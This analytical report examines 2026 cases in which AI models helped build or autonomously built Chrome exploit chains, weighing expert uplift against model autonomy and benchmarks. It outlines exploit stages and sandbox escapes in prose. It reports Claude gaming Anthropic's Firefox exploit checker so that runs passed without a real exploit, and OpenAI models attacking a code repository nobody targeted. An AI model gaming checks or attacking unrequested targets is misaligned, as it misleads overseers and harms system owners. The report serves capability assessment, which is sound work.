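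VPN Central's report *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* calls the result "expensive, slow, and expert-driven", but only "expert-driven" seems right. A week is short compared with the 22-day median in the RAND data, which excludes the search for a flaw, and $2,283 would not pay a specialist for long. However, public patches gave Hacktron a head start that a team looking for zero-days doesn't get.

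Expert supervision may have mattered a great deal. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* identifies the April model as Opus 4.6, which had almost always failed in Anthropic's Firefox experiment. With a person supervising it, the same model completed two exploit stages against Chrome's engine in a week. The comparison is loose because the engines differ and Hacktron could pick the easiest flaw from those fixed across nine versions. The benefit of supervision may also have been brief, since by July a newer model needed only limited nudges from Pedhapati to write a renderer exploit for a recent Chrome.

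### Calif and the newcomer

Calif found its first flaw, in the GPU process, in early March and the flaws in the script engine about a month later. Within two weeks of that, it had working exploits for the renderer. By early May it could demonstrate the whole chain on Windows, but not reliably, so the team tuned it on and off for a few more weeks until it worked nearly every time.

Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, had almost no background in browser research, so Calif's case fits the broad reading of "professional" better than the narrow one. It shows AI helping a security company move into browser exploitation.

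Luong found the GPU flaws with Google's Gemini model, without letting it act on its own. The team chose what information to give the model, asked for a shortlist of flaws that might be exploitable, and then debated each one with it. Calif considers the choice of information the decisive factor in finding the flaws. Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex did more of the later exploit work.

Calif says it did the project for fun and had no financial motive, but it has a commercial connection to AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes Calif as a founding partner in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software.

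### XBOW's six days

XBOW built its chain between 2 and 7 August, after months of preparation. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the company set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built the August chain with a group of AI agents, which are models that can run tools and carry out a task over many steps.

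XBOW split the work into parallel efforts instead of asking a single agent for a complete exploit. One effort was a broad search for flaws, three covered one stage each, and another joined the stages together. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploits. The finished chain began in the script engine, used a flaw in the code that handles animated images to leave the inner sandbox, and ended in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the main sandbox.

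#### Spare parts

XBOW also prepared backup routes and built the stages so that it could replace one without rebuilding the others. One version of the chain relied on a flaw that Google already knew about, so XBOW swapped in another part.

Having a spare flaw for every stage could make exploit chains much less fragile. At RAND's disclosure rate of 5.7 percent a year, a three-flaw chain has about a 16 percent chance of losing at least one flaw within a year. With spares, the chain would break only if both flaws for the same stage were disclosed. The chance of that is 0.057², or about 0.3 percent, for each stage and about 1 percent for the whole chain. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the disclosure rate predates AI-assisted bug finding and whoever finds one flaw in a piece of code may well find another nearby. Teams that once struggled to finish a single chain rarely had the resources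 to build spares, but easier exploit development makes spares more realistic.

#### What Google confirmed

Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws, and gave XBOW the first $250,000 reward for a full chain under rules it had introduced in April. With that payment, the company best placed to judge confirmed that the chain worked. Risky Business' *Researcher scores 250 000 for Chrome bug* reports that Google had already paid the same amount in 2025 to a researcher known as Micky, for a single escape from Chrome's sandbox.

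The six days, the $40,000 bill and the division of labour all come from XBOW, which reconstructed the bill from its own usage logs. Google's payment doesn't confirm how XBOW built the exploit.

XBOW's choice of model also weakens part of the case for professionals, because if experts can build a full chain with a general model, early access to a specialised one is less of an advantage than it looks. XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI's more specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber reached the news only after XBOW had finished, in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Attackers with similar skills could therefore have attempted the same thing at about the same time, provided the model didn't refuse their requests.

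### Only one of the three is a full chain

XBOW's chain meets the definition of a full chain. It starts with a web page and ends with code running on the Windows machine outside Chrome's sandbox, and the victim doesn't have to click or download anything.

Calif calls its exploit a full chain, but it does not qualify because it ends in the GPU process, which is sandboxed on Windows. Calif also demonstrated its GPU technique on Linux, where Chromium lists that process as unsandboxed, but it demonstrated the complete chain on Windows. Calif's chain used five flaws but got less far than XBOW's, which used three.

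Hacktron's exploit falls short of a full chain. Discord's main window has no sandbox, so the exploit never had to escape one, and against an ordinary Chrome it would amount to a renderer exploit. An attacker would also need another flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit to a user. The technical notes list the target as a test build of Chrome 138 on a Mac, not Discord.

Pedhapati thought exploiting sandboxed apps was feasible. He was about 60 percent confident that he could take over Anthropic's desktop app for a few thousand dollars if he supervised the AI enough, but he had run out of patience for supervising it. In April, he saw his own attention as the limit on his output.

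### What the experts contributed

#### Choosing what to work on

In each case, people decided where the models should look. Pedhapati picked an app that he knew could be exploited with only two flaws. Calif chose which material to give Gemini. XBOW's researchers chose the targets and gave the agents context.

Deciding what deserves attention can determine whether the rest of the work is useful, because Chrome's source code is enormous and a model can hold only part of it in context at once. Calif lists this among the things people still do better than models, along with drawing on experience of how exploits come together and following long chains of reasoning across many layers of a system.

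Such choices take little time compared with the work they direct, so one expert can guide a lot of computing. The choices may also be easier to automate than they seem. Once an expert has divided a browser attack into stages, someone could build those stages into software and reuse them. XBOW's parallel efforts already resemble this approach, and its researchers had an earlier chain to learn from.

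#### Abandoning dead ends

Pedhapati spent much of his time on this. A model that has misunderstood a flaw can keep producing plausible new attempts, each of which costs money. It takes some knowledge to see that the 15th attempt won't be any better than the 14th and end the session. XBOW's researchers likewise challenged their agents' results and redirected the agents' searches.

After Claude had tried many strategies by itself, Calif got it past one obstacle with a single hint. Hours of human work are therefore a poor measure of how much the human contributed.

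#### Deciding which flaws to join

A flaw that is powerful on its own may be useless in a chain if it doesn't provide what the next stage needs. XBOW's agents worked on the stages separately, and the researchers decided which results to combine. Pedhapati chose the second of his two flaws himself.

The expert's judgement partly serves to save money on computing. With enough computing power, a team could have agents try every combination of the flaws it has. Ten candidates for each of three stages would make 1,000 possible chains, and an expert who could rule out half the candidates at each stage would cut that to 125. The saving grows with the number of flaws, so cheap flaws could make this skill more valuable for a while.

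#### Checking the results

Experts also had to check whether the models' claims were true. Hacktron published Claude's explanation of its own exploit. In one passage, Claude contradicts itself about what a test in the exploit detects, corrects itself, and then corrects the correction. Hacktron reports that the exploit worked anyway, but a confused explanation won't help a team that needs to understand the exploit to repair it after the next browser update.

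Calif checked reliability by testing finished exploits against the standard it had set. This kind of check requires much less expertise.

### What the models did better

Models did much of the tedious work. Small changes in how a program's memory is arranged can make a memory exploit fail, and developers often spend weeks adjusting for them. Calif told Claude and Codex how reliable it wanted the exploit to be, and the models did the tuning with very little guidance. Calif could have done the tuning by hand but preferred to spend the time on other things.

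If models can do most of the tuning, an established team could finish exploits it would once have abandoned as unreliable, even if the models found no new flaws.

XBOW could also run agents in parallel, looking for flaws in several parts of Chrome at once and starting on each stage of the exploit chain before the previous one was ready. A human team can do the same only by adding people, and few people have the skills. XBOW spent about $6,700 a day on its models, compared with roughly $330 for Hacktron, so higher spending may explain part of its speed.

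The models also contributed knowledge that the team lacked. Calif could read data from the GPU process only in a distorted form and didn't know how to recover the original exactly. Claude supplied a theorem about computer arithmetic that solved the problem. Calif's researchers might eventually have found it themselves or asked a mathematician, but they would first have needed to know that such a theorem might exist.

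Faster tuning and search save time for people who could already build chains, while supplying missing knowledge lets people attempt work outside their speciality, as Luong did. The second effect may matter more for the supply of chains, because there are many more capable security researchers than browser exploit specialists.

None of the three cases clearly shows an established browser exploit team getting faster. Hacktron's case comes closest, because Pedhapati had done similar work before, but he was adapting known flaws. XBOW had built its first Chrome chain only months earlier, also with AI. The firms that have sold browser chains to governments for years have not published anything comparable and have good reasons not to.

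### How long would it have taken without AI?

Dolan-Gavitt said a Chrome full chain before language models "would take a team of four around 6-9 months", or 24 to 36 person-months. Calif estimated half a year to a year for a top firm. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said a former intelligence agency specialist had told him that such operations used to take about six months, according to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, which relays reporting by The Register.

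The overlap between the three estimates gives them a little support, but all three are recollections, and people in a small field may be repeating the same rule of thumb. None of the companies had a comparable team attack the same version of Chrome without AI.

#### XBOW's speed-up depends on what counts

The size of XBOW's gain depends heavily on how much of its earlier work belongs in the calculation. Six days is about 0.3 person-months for one researcher, assuming 21 working days in a month. If the two months spent on the first chain are added, the first chain has to count as output too, so the baseline doubles to between 48 and 72 person-months. The number of people who worked on that first chain makes a large difference:

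| Work included | XBOW's person-months | Baseline in person-months | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| August chain only, one person | 0.3 | 24–36 | 84–126 times |
| Both chains, one person on the first | 2.3 | 48–72 | about 20–30 times |
| Both chains, four people on the first | 8.3 | 48–72 | about 6–9 times |

Any other preparation between January and August would lower these numbers further. The gain in the last row is still very large, but it is less than a tenth of the gain in the first.

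XBOW used AI for both chains, so the drop from two months to six days can't show what AI adds. The drop may reflect practice, reusable parts, a better model or a larger computing budget. It suggests that teams keep getting faster after they adopt AI, and for a regular supply of chains that would matter more than one quick success.

#### Calif compared itself with somebody else

In calendar time, Calif was two to four times as fast as it estimated a top firm would be. The difference in labour is probably larger. If Calif's three members worked half-time, they used 4.5 person-months, while a firm with three full-time people would have used 18 to 36, or four to eight times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because Calif gives neither its own hours nor the size of the firm it had in mind.

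More importantly, Calif's comparison is between a team that included a browser newcomer and established specialists, so it doesn't measure uplift. Without AI, Calif's team might have taken much longer than those specialists, or never finished, so the uplift for Calif could be greater than the estimate implies. The uplift for the specialists could be smaller, since they already knew much of what Calif's researchers had to learn.

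Calif's later work on the programming language PHP comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. According to Tom's Hardware, the PHP Foundation had known about a flaw since 2024 without finding a way to exploit or fix it. Calif started examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and one of its researchers identified the exploitable vulnerability on 11 August. OpenAI's researchers identified it later the same day. Some of the difference must be due to the change of people, because the PHP Foundation's people were maintaining a programming language, while Calif's staff look for exploitable flaws for a living.

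#### Reasons to expect exaggeration

All the published cases are successes. If 20 companies tried to build a Chrome chain with AI and three succeeded, those three would write blog posts and the rest would probably publish nothing. Comparing the fastest published project with a typical one from before AI also overstates the gain, because earlier projects also varied in how long they took.

The finished products may not be comparable either. XBOW's demonstration opens the Windows calculator, which is the usual harmless way to prove that an attacker can run a program. If the old six to nine months included making a chain ready for a government customer, XBOW's six days did not include all of that work.

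The companies also stand to gain from impressive figures. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* pages advertise its AI testing service at $350, against $4,000 for XBOW's, so two of the three companies compete to sell AI security work. This gives them a reason to stress what AI can do, but they also want customers to value their staff. According to Playtech, Dolan-Gavitt told The Register that the team had used quite a lot of human expertise and judgement, and cautioned against concluding that a model could repeat the attack alone. That caution is a little more credible because it doesn't help to sell an automated product.

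#### Did AI make the chain possible?

Despite these doubts, XBOW's chain is probably attributable. Even if the baseline were ten times too long, one researcher without AI would still have needed more than two months to build a chain, instead of six days.

Even without AI, a larger team might have had a chain by August. XBOW estimated that four specialists starting full-time at the January meeting could have finished between July and October. But XBOW would have had to commit four scarce people for most of a year, and would have had one chain instead of two.

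Spread over 24 to 36 person-months, a $250,000 reward comes to about $7,000 to $10,000 per person-month, before equipment and with no guarantee of success, so the company might not have thought the work worthwhile. For the August chain, XBOW had $210,000 left after paying for the models. If the old estimates are even roughly right, AI makes it profitable to build chains that companies would not have attempted before. This increases the total supply of chains, although those that earn a bounty go to Google for repair rather than to an attacker.

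### Phones and Macs

There is little evidence for phones. The clearest published examples come from Anthropic, which in October described attacks that an unreleased model had developed with little human help. These attacks are better evidence of what models can do than of how much AI helps a mobile exploit team, and neither of the two closest to phones is a full chain.

One exploit could let a malicious website read data that Apple's Safari browser held for other sites, including cookies and browsing history. Apple fixed the main flaw in an update for iPhones and iPads, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). Reading this data could be very damaging to a victim, but bypassing the separation between websites doesn't give an attacker control outside the browser's sandbox.

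The other extracts photos and other personal data from a locked Android phone. The attacker must have the phone and connect to it by cable, so this is useful to a thief or a police laboratory but not to a remote attacker. Anthropic says Google has fixed the problem. Mynavi News notes that The Hacker News could not find a matching fix in public records.

The Mac evidence is stronger. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) describes another Anthropic attack that started from a web page in Chrome on a Mac and opened the calculator outside the browser's sandbox. That is a full chain on a desktop computer, again with little human help.

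The gains on desktop Chrome may not carry over to phones. Chrome's developers publish most of its source code, and XBOW's agents searched it directly. Much of a phone's software is closed, so a team first has to work out what the code does. Models can help with this. Kumari reports that Claude analysed closed Google software as well as open Android components, and tested its work on a Pixel 9. But a phone chain also has to get through the app sandbox. An established mobile team already knows the system and has the devices for testing, so it could gain a lot from AI, but no published case measures how much.

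## What models have done with little or no expert help

In all three team cases, skilled people steered the models throughout. During the same months, Anthropic and Hacktron set models to work on browsers and operating systems with much less help. If one of those runs produced a full chain before any team did, the claim is wrong about which route produced the first one. If such runs also become cheap and dependable, the claim could turn out to be wrong about which route supplies full chains regularly.

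### Two exploits in March, 181 in April

Models did poorly at first. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 tried to exploit Firefox flaws that Anthropic had reported to Mozilla. It attacked Firefox's script engine running by itself, without the browser sandbox. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file on a separate machine and save a copy of it, neither of which the engine should allow. In about 350 attempts, Opus 4.6 exploited only two of the flaws.

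Anthropic's staff did a lot to get Claude even that far. They chose the flaws, prepared the engine and wrote hints into the prompts to point the model at different parts of the code. They built an automatic checker and tightened it several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. They also took one exploit apart by hand to confirm it was genuine. Five other Claude models failed the test completely. Ben Asher and colleagues stressed that Claude was not yet writing full chains.

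A month later, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in another 29 attempts. Those counts are exactly 72.4 and 11.6 percent of 250, the rates Tom's Hardware gave for full and partial success. The rates therefore appear to be shares of 250 attempts, although Tom's Hardware described the 72.4 percent as a share of the flaws. The March test had used dozens of flaws, so many of the 181 exploits probably attack the same ones.

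The comparison still poses a problem for the claim that experts assisted by AI are the likelier first route to full exploit chains. With one new model, the success rate rose from under 1 percent to 72 percent. An expert who turned half of the remaining failures into successes would raise it only to 86 percent, about 1.2 times as high. However, each success is at best a renderer exploit, which is only one part of a full chain.

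### The April browser exploit

Mythos Preview's four-flaw browser exploit went much further. If the account by Carlini and colleagues is right, it was a full chain. They announced it on 7 April, after about a month of testing, but had to withhold most details of their findings because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found.

It is unclear how much people helped with this exploit. In the passage announcing it, Carlini and colleagues describe exploits against Linux and FreeBSD as autonomous, but they don't use the word for this one. The omission may just be loose phrasing, but specialists ran these tests and could have chosen the flaws or helped to join the stages.

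The FreeBSD exploit is the better example of human help becoming unnecessary. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, an outside research firm had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with substantial human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. The exploit gives an attacker complete control of a FreeBSD server over the network without logging in. It isn't a full chain because it doesn't have to escape an application sandbox.

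Anthropic's software for finding flaws was also simple. It put the program being tested in a container cut off from the internet and asked Claude, in effect, to find a security flaw. Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one, and separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. An ordinary software engineer could write something like this, so expertise built into the tools is a less likely explanation for the overnight exploits by engineers without security training.

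Those engineers did work at the company that made the model, with specialists nearby, and Carlini and colleagues don't suggest that any of them built a browser chain. But in May, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) said the most concerning thing about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into primitives and then combine those into complete attacks.

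### Patches turned into exploits

A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could use that information with their safeguards turned off.

In the first part, the models received 18 patches for Firefox's script engine. With each patch, they got the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. They had to trigger the flaw and then turn the resulting crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 14 flaws and exploited eight. Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

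Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before Firefox users would have received the fix for that flaw. It finished all eight in roughly 12 hours, but this counts only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and is effectively the time it would take if the model worked on all the flaws in parallel. Like the earlier Firefox tests, this test involved only the engine, without the browser's sandbox.

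The second part was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. The models were given 21 patched flaws in the Windows kernel, and Mythos Preview exploited eight of them at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model exploited any. Each exploit starts from an ordinary user account on the machine and ends with complete control of it. Xiao and colleagues call these full exploit chains, but in a browser chain they would be useful only at the end, after other exploits had done the earlier steps.

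Nobody in the study tried to combine the eight exploits for a browser's engine with the eight for taking over an operating system, and the 64 possible pairings may not work as full chains. The engine exploits attack Firefox's engine outside the browser. A real renderer also has fewer privileges than the user account in the Windows test, so it might not be able to reach the kernel flaws.

Nobody helped the models during the attempts, but specialists had beforehand selected flaws that a computer could grade, prepared a readable version of the Windows code and built the test machines. Automatic tests checked the results. For Windows, another model also read the records of each attempt to rule out cheating, and for Firefox, a model and people removed duplicate exploits. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits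 in an afternoon. That conclusion goes further than their experiment, because specialists prepared the experiment.

The Windows results also weaken experts' advantage in choosing which flaws to pursue. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to attract working exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained complete control through one from the "unlikely" group. A professional team with limited time would reasonably skip such a flaw, but someone with a strong enough model can try it for a few thousand dollars.

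### Hacktron's July run

In July, Pedhapati gave three model configurations a recent version of Chrome's script engine and asked them to search its published security fixes for flaws to exploit. He set three stages: gain control of memory inside the inner sandbox, escape that sandbox, and run a program.

GPT-5.6 Sol in its "Ultra" setting completed all three in three days for $1,597, about 30 percent less than Hacktron had spent in April. Pedhapati had picked the second flaw himself then, but this time the model found all three flaws it used. It delegated much of the work to 74 copies of itself. The other two, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its "Medium" setting, got stuck, and Pedhapati stopped them.

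The result is a renderer exploit, although he calls it a full Chrome chain. All three flaws are in the script engine, and none breaches Chrome's main sandbox. A renderer inside that sandbox can't normally start another program, so the sandbox was almost certainly off when the exploit opened the calculator. The flaws were also n-days whose fixes the model could read.

How the model worked is more important than how far it got. In April, Pedhapati had to pull Claude out of dead ends, but in July he found that Sol Ultra usually recognised a bad idea and went back to another one. It also kept track of a long investigation, although Calif had counted long chains of reasoning as a human strength. The main copy had to condense its working memory 33 times, dropping about 93 percent of it each time, but it recovered the details from notes and test results it had saved.

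Pedhapati did give some hints, and "limited nudges" could describe anything from encouragement to a decisive idea like Calif's single hint.

### The October attacks

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attacks developed with an unreleased research model. The attack on Chrome on a Mac matters most for the claim. According to Mynavi News, it used four flaws in sequence. The first corrupted the JavaScript engine's memory and the second allowed an escape from the inner sandbox, which gave control of the renderer. The third revealed the memory layout of the privileged browser process, and the fourth let the attacker run code outside the main sandbox.

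Kumari reports that, unlike Hacktron's July exploit, this one worked against a standard Chrome setup. The attack on Linux was in some ways more alarming because it needed no user. According to IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*, the attack took 53 minutes to gain complete control of a vulnerable server over the network, including 48 minutes to extract a single piece of information from the kernel. Like the FreeBSD exploit, it isn't a full chain.

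Google has confirmed many of the individual flaws. It assigned identifiers to 62 that Anthropic reported in Chrome, including 13 sandbox escapes and 21 that could compromise the renderer, and had patched them all by Chrome 156. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* reports that Google's release notes credit Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" for several of them.

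But fixing the flaws doesn't confirm that Claude joined them into a working chain with little help. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that Anthropic published the results itself, that the model isn't public and that no record exists of anyone independently repeating the tests.

Anthropic's statement that the attacks had serious effects "with little to no user interaction" can also mislead, because the "user" is the victim, who at most has to open a web page or connect to a server, and not the researchers. IT之家 reports that Claude found the flaws and wrote the exploits itself after the researchers' initial prompts. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* describes a platform that ran many agents in parallel, some reading code and others looking for ways to reach protected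 data or get around restrictions. The article adds that Anthropic doesn't explain how much its researchers contributed at each step.

### What "autonomous" covers

Here is who did what in each case:

| Case | Choice of target | Tooling | Judgement during the work | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox's engine, March | Staff chose the flaws | Built by staff | The model, with hints in the prompts | Automatic, then staff |
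| Mythos Preview's browser exploit, April | Anthropic staff | Built by staff | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Overnight exploits by engineers, April | Engineers without security training | Anthropic's | The model | Unclear |
| Exploits from patches, June | Staff chose the patches | Built by staff | The model | Automatic, a second model and some manual review |
| Hacktron, July | Pedhapati chose Chrome, the model chose the flaws | Set up by Pedhapati | The model, with some hints | Pedhapati |
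| Chrome on a Mac, October | Anthropic staff | Built by staff | Mostly the model | Anthropic, while Google fixed the flaws |

There are at least five degrees of human involvement:

- **Directed work:** an expert keeps choosing flaws, tasks or next steps, as in all three team cases.
- **Nudged work:** the model chooses its own steps, but a person gives it a few short hints. Hacktron's July run is an example.
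- **Prepared runs:** specialists choose the flaws, assemble the material and build the checker, then leave the model alone. The Firefox and patch tests worked this way.
- **Bare requests:** a person names a program, asks for a flaw or an exploit and comes back later, like the engineers at Anthropic.
- **Unrequested attacks:** the model picks a target that nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI's models did this in the summer when they broke into the code repository, but no such attack has involved a full chain.

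Prepared runs and bare requests both count as autonomous runs, but only a successful bare request shows that the person asking didn't need to be an expert. A prepared run shows that a model can do the technical work once an expert has made the task manageable. The October chain falls somewhere between nudged work and a bare request, and Anthropic hasn't given enough detail to place it more exactly.

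The expert time spent on preparation also falls per exploit as models reuse the work. If a specialist spends a month (160 working hours) building a test environment and models use it to write a thousand exploits, the specialist's contribution is about ten minutes per exploit. So a run that depended on expert preparation can still weaken the claim about regular supply.

### Will computing budgets matter more than people?

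In January, before any of these results, Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how much computing it could pay for rather than how many hackers it employed.

Heelan built agents on two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and asked them to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. An Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw. Heelan set six scenarios with different protections and goals, and the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

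Most scenarios took less than an hour, and Opus 4.5's budget was about $30 a run. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

Heelan thinks computing becomes the limit on a task when a model can search for solutions without human help, so that spending more lets it explore more possibilities, and when there is a fast, accurate way to check its answers without a person. Exploit development seems to meet both conditions. It also happens offline, where a failed attempt costs only money. When an attacker is moving around inside a victim's network, one wrong step can reveal them and end the operation.

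Heelan cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents exploited known gaps in the protections instead of inventing new ways to defeat them. He added that human exploit developers usually do the same.

The first caveat is already much weaker. By July, models had exploited the script engines of both Firefox and Chrome, though mostly through previously discovered flaws. Pedhapati now agrees with Heelan and considers exploit development largely solved for anyone with a strong enough model and enough compute. He argues that an exploit has many measurable intermediate steps, so a model can keep the attempts that make progress and discard the rest.

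Heelan's own results show a limit to his argument, though. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Medium setting kept returning to the same failed approaches, and more time didn't help. Opus 4.6 needed hundreds of attempts for its two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.8 several times came close to exploiting a Windows flaw but never finished. Spending more on a model helps only once the model is good enough to learn from its failures. Heelan allows for this, since his first condition requires a basic level of ability, but it means access to the best models may matter as much as the budget.

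Checking answers has also been harder than he suggested. Anthropic had to keep repairing its Firefox checker, and its Windows test needed a second model to look for cheating. These were simple checks of whether an exploit worked at all, while a customer would also want to know whether it works on other devices and software versions.

Even if computing power is the limit, experts can get more out of it. If an unattended attempt cost $40,000, as XBOW's August chain did, it would have to succeed 16 percent of the time to break even on Google's $250,000 reward. An attempt that worked 8 percent of the time would lose money on average, but an expert who doubled that rate could bring it to break-even. If a buyer paid $1 million, the same attempt would break even at 4 percent, and the expert would be less necessary.

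Even if Heelan is right, amateurs might not benefit much. Governments and the companies that already sell to them are among the groups with the most money for computing, so they might produce the first large supply of AI-built chains. In that case, the models would gradually replace their exploit developers rather than make them more productive.

### Which came first?

The dates for Anthropic's results are publication dates, so the work itself happened earlier.

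| Date in 2026 | Builder | Route | How far it got | Full chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Model | Firefox's script engine | No |
| Probably around March | XBOW, first chain | Team | Through Chrome | Yes, by XBOW's account |
| 7 April | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Model, human help unclear | Through a browser's and the operating system's sandboxes | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
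| April | Hacktron, Opus 4.6 | Team | Chrome's engine and inner sandbox | No |
| Early May | Calif | Team | Chrome's sandboxed GPU process on Windows | No |
| 8 June | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Model | From a Windows user account to complete control | No |
| July | Hacktron, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Model, with hints | Chrome's engine and inner sandbox | No |
| 2–7 August | XBOW, second chain | Team | Outside Chrome's sandbox on Windows | Yes, confirmed by Google |
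| 27 October | Anthropic, unreleased model | Model, little human help | Outside Chrome's sandbox on a Mac | Yes, by Anthropic's account |

Who demonstrated a full chain first depends on how much proof is required. Anthropic announced one first, but XBOW may have finished its first around the same time, since it set itself the challenge in January and took two months. Neither company has published enough to settle the order. If the browser's maker has to confirm the chain, XBOW's August chain came first.

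The model-built Chrome chain from October may date from within weeks of XBOW's August chain, or even before it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic waited 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details. If it did so for every flaw in the Chrome chain, Google had patched them all by about 12 September, and Claude must have found them before that.

No one is publicly known to have used any of these chains in a real attack. The closest case involves a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. According to Kumari, Hacktron's AI found the flaw on its own, and Google saw attackers exploiting it after its public disclosure. But the attackers could have written their exploits without AI, and the flaw isn't part of a full chain.

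Neither route has clearly begun to produce full chains regularly. XBOW has built two and Anthropic has announced two, which is too few to compare. Anthropic's stock of parts is more informative, because its 21 ways to compromise Chrome's renderer and 13 sandbox escapes make 273 possible pairs. Many wouldn't fit together, and some would need another flaw to leave the inner sandbox, but a team with that many parts could quickly replace one that stopped working. Google has patched all 34 because Anthropic reported them, whereas an exploit seller running the same search would have kept them secret.

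## What tests of AI working alone leave out

Anthropic and Hacktron mostly wanted to see how far a model gets without human help. The claim about professionals is about what exploit developers can do with a model that they couldn't do without it, and the model's score when working alone doesn't establish that.

### Three quantities on one task

Take a single task, such as building a full chain against a particular version of Chrome within eight weeks. Three quantities matter:

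- **H** is the chance that experts complete the task with their usual tools and no AI.
- **A** is the chance that the model completes it alone.
- **T** is the chance that the experts and the model complete it together.

Uplift is T − H. A doesn't appear in that formula, and two models with the same A can give very different uplift.

Suppose the chain has five stages and each takes an expert four weeks. Working alone, the expert needs 20 weeks and misses the deadline, so H = 0. Suppose also that there are two models. The first produces nothing useful at any stage. The second finishes four stages in a week but always fails at the fifth. Both score A = 0 because neither completes the chain. With the first model, the expert still needs 20 weeks, so T = 0. With the second, the expert takes over after a week, finishes in week five and meets the deadline, so T = 1 even though H and A are both 0.

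Over 50 working weeks, the expert's output rises from 2.5 chains to 10, assuming the expert can build on the model's work without studying it. If understanding and repairing that work takes three weeks per chain, output rises only to about six chains, and if it takes 15 weeks, output does not rise.

A becomes informative when it is high. If a team can always fall back on whichever partner would have succeeded alone, T is at least as large as both H and A. Uplift is then at least A − H (or zero, if that is negative) and at most 1 − H. Here is the range when experts alone succeed 5 percent of the time:

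| Model alone (A) | Smallest possible uplift | Largest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 95 points |
| 20% | 15 points | 95 points |
| 60% | 55 points | 95 points |
| 95% | 90 points | 95 points |

When AI working alone scores zero, the uplift it gives an expert could be small or large. A score of 95 percent nearly fixes the uplift, but it also means the expert can add at most 5 points to the AI's score (T − A). AI makes professionals more productive without replacing them only while their score with AI (T) is well above both their score without it (H) and the AI's score alone (A).

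### How ExploitBench and ExploitGym work

According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too easy for both, which hid a large gap in exploit skill. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May 2026, but both test the model working alone.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's script engine. The model gets the source code, the patch, a short description and standard tools. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one action. V8's inner sandbox stays on. Software grades 16 separate abilities, which fall into five tiers:

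1. Reach the patched code.
2. Trigger the flaw.
3. Build primitives that work inside the inner sandbox.
4. Build primitives that work outside it.
5. Take control of the process and run code.

(Lee and Brumley number the tiers in the reverse order.) The grader changes the memory layout between three rounds and gives credit for primitives and code execution only if they work in every round. An exploit with a memory address copied from an earlier round therefore fails. In the unaided runs, 429 submissions contained such addresses. Each model gets three attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley count everything it achieves in any of them.

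*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with simpler grading. Its 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to run unauthorized code and fetch a secret. Another model then checks that the first model exploited the intended flaw. Standard protections such as V8's inner sandbox are off by default, and partial progress earns no credit.

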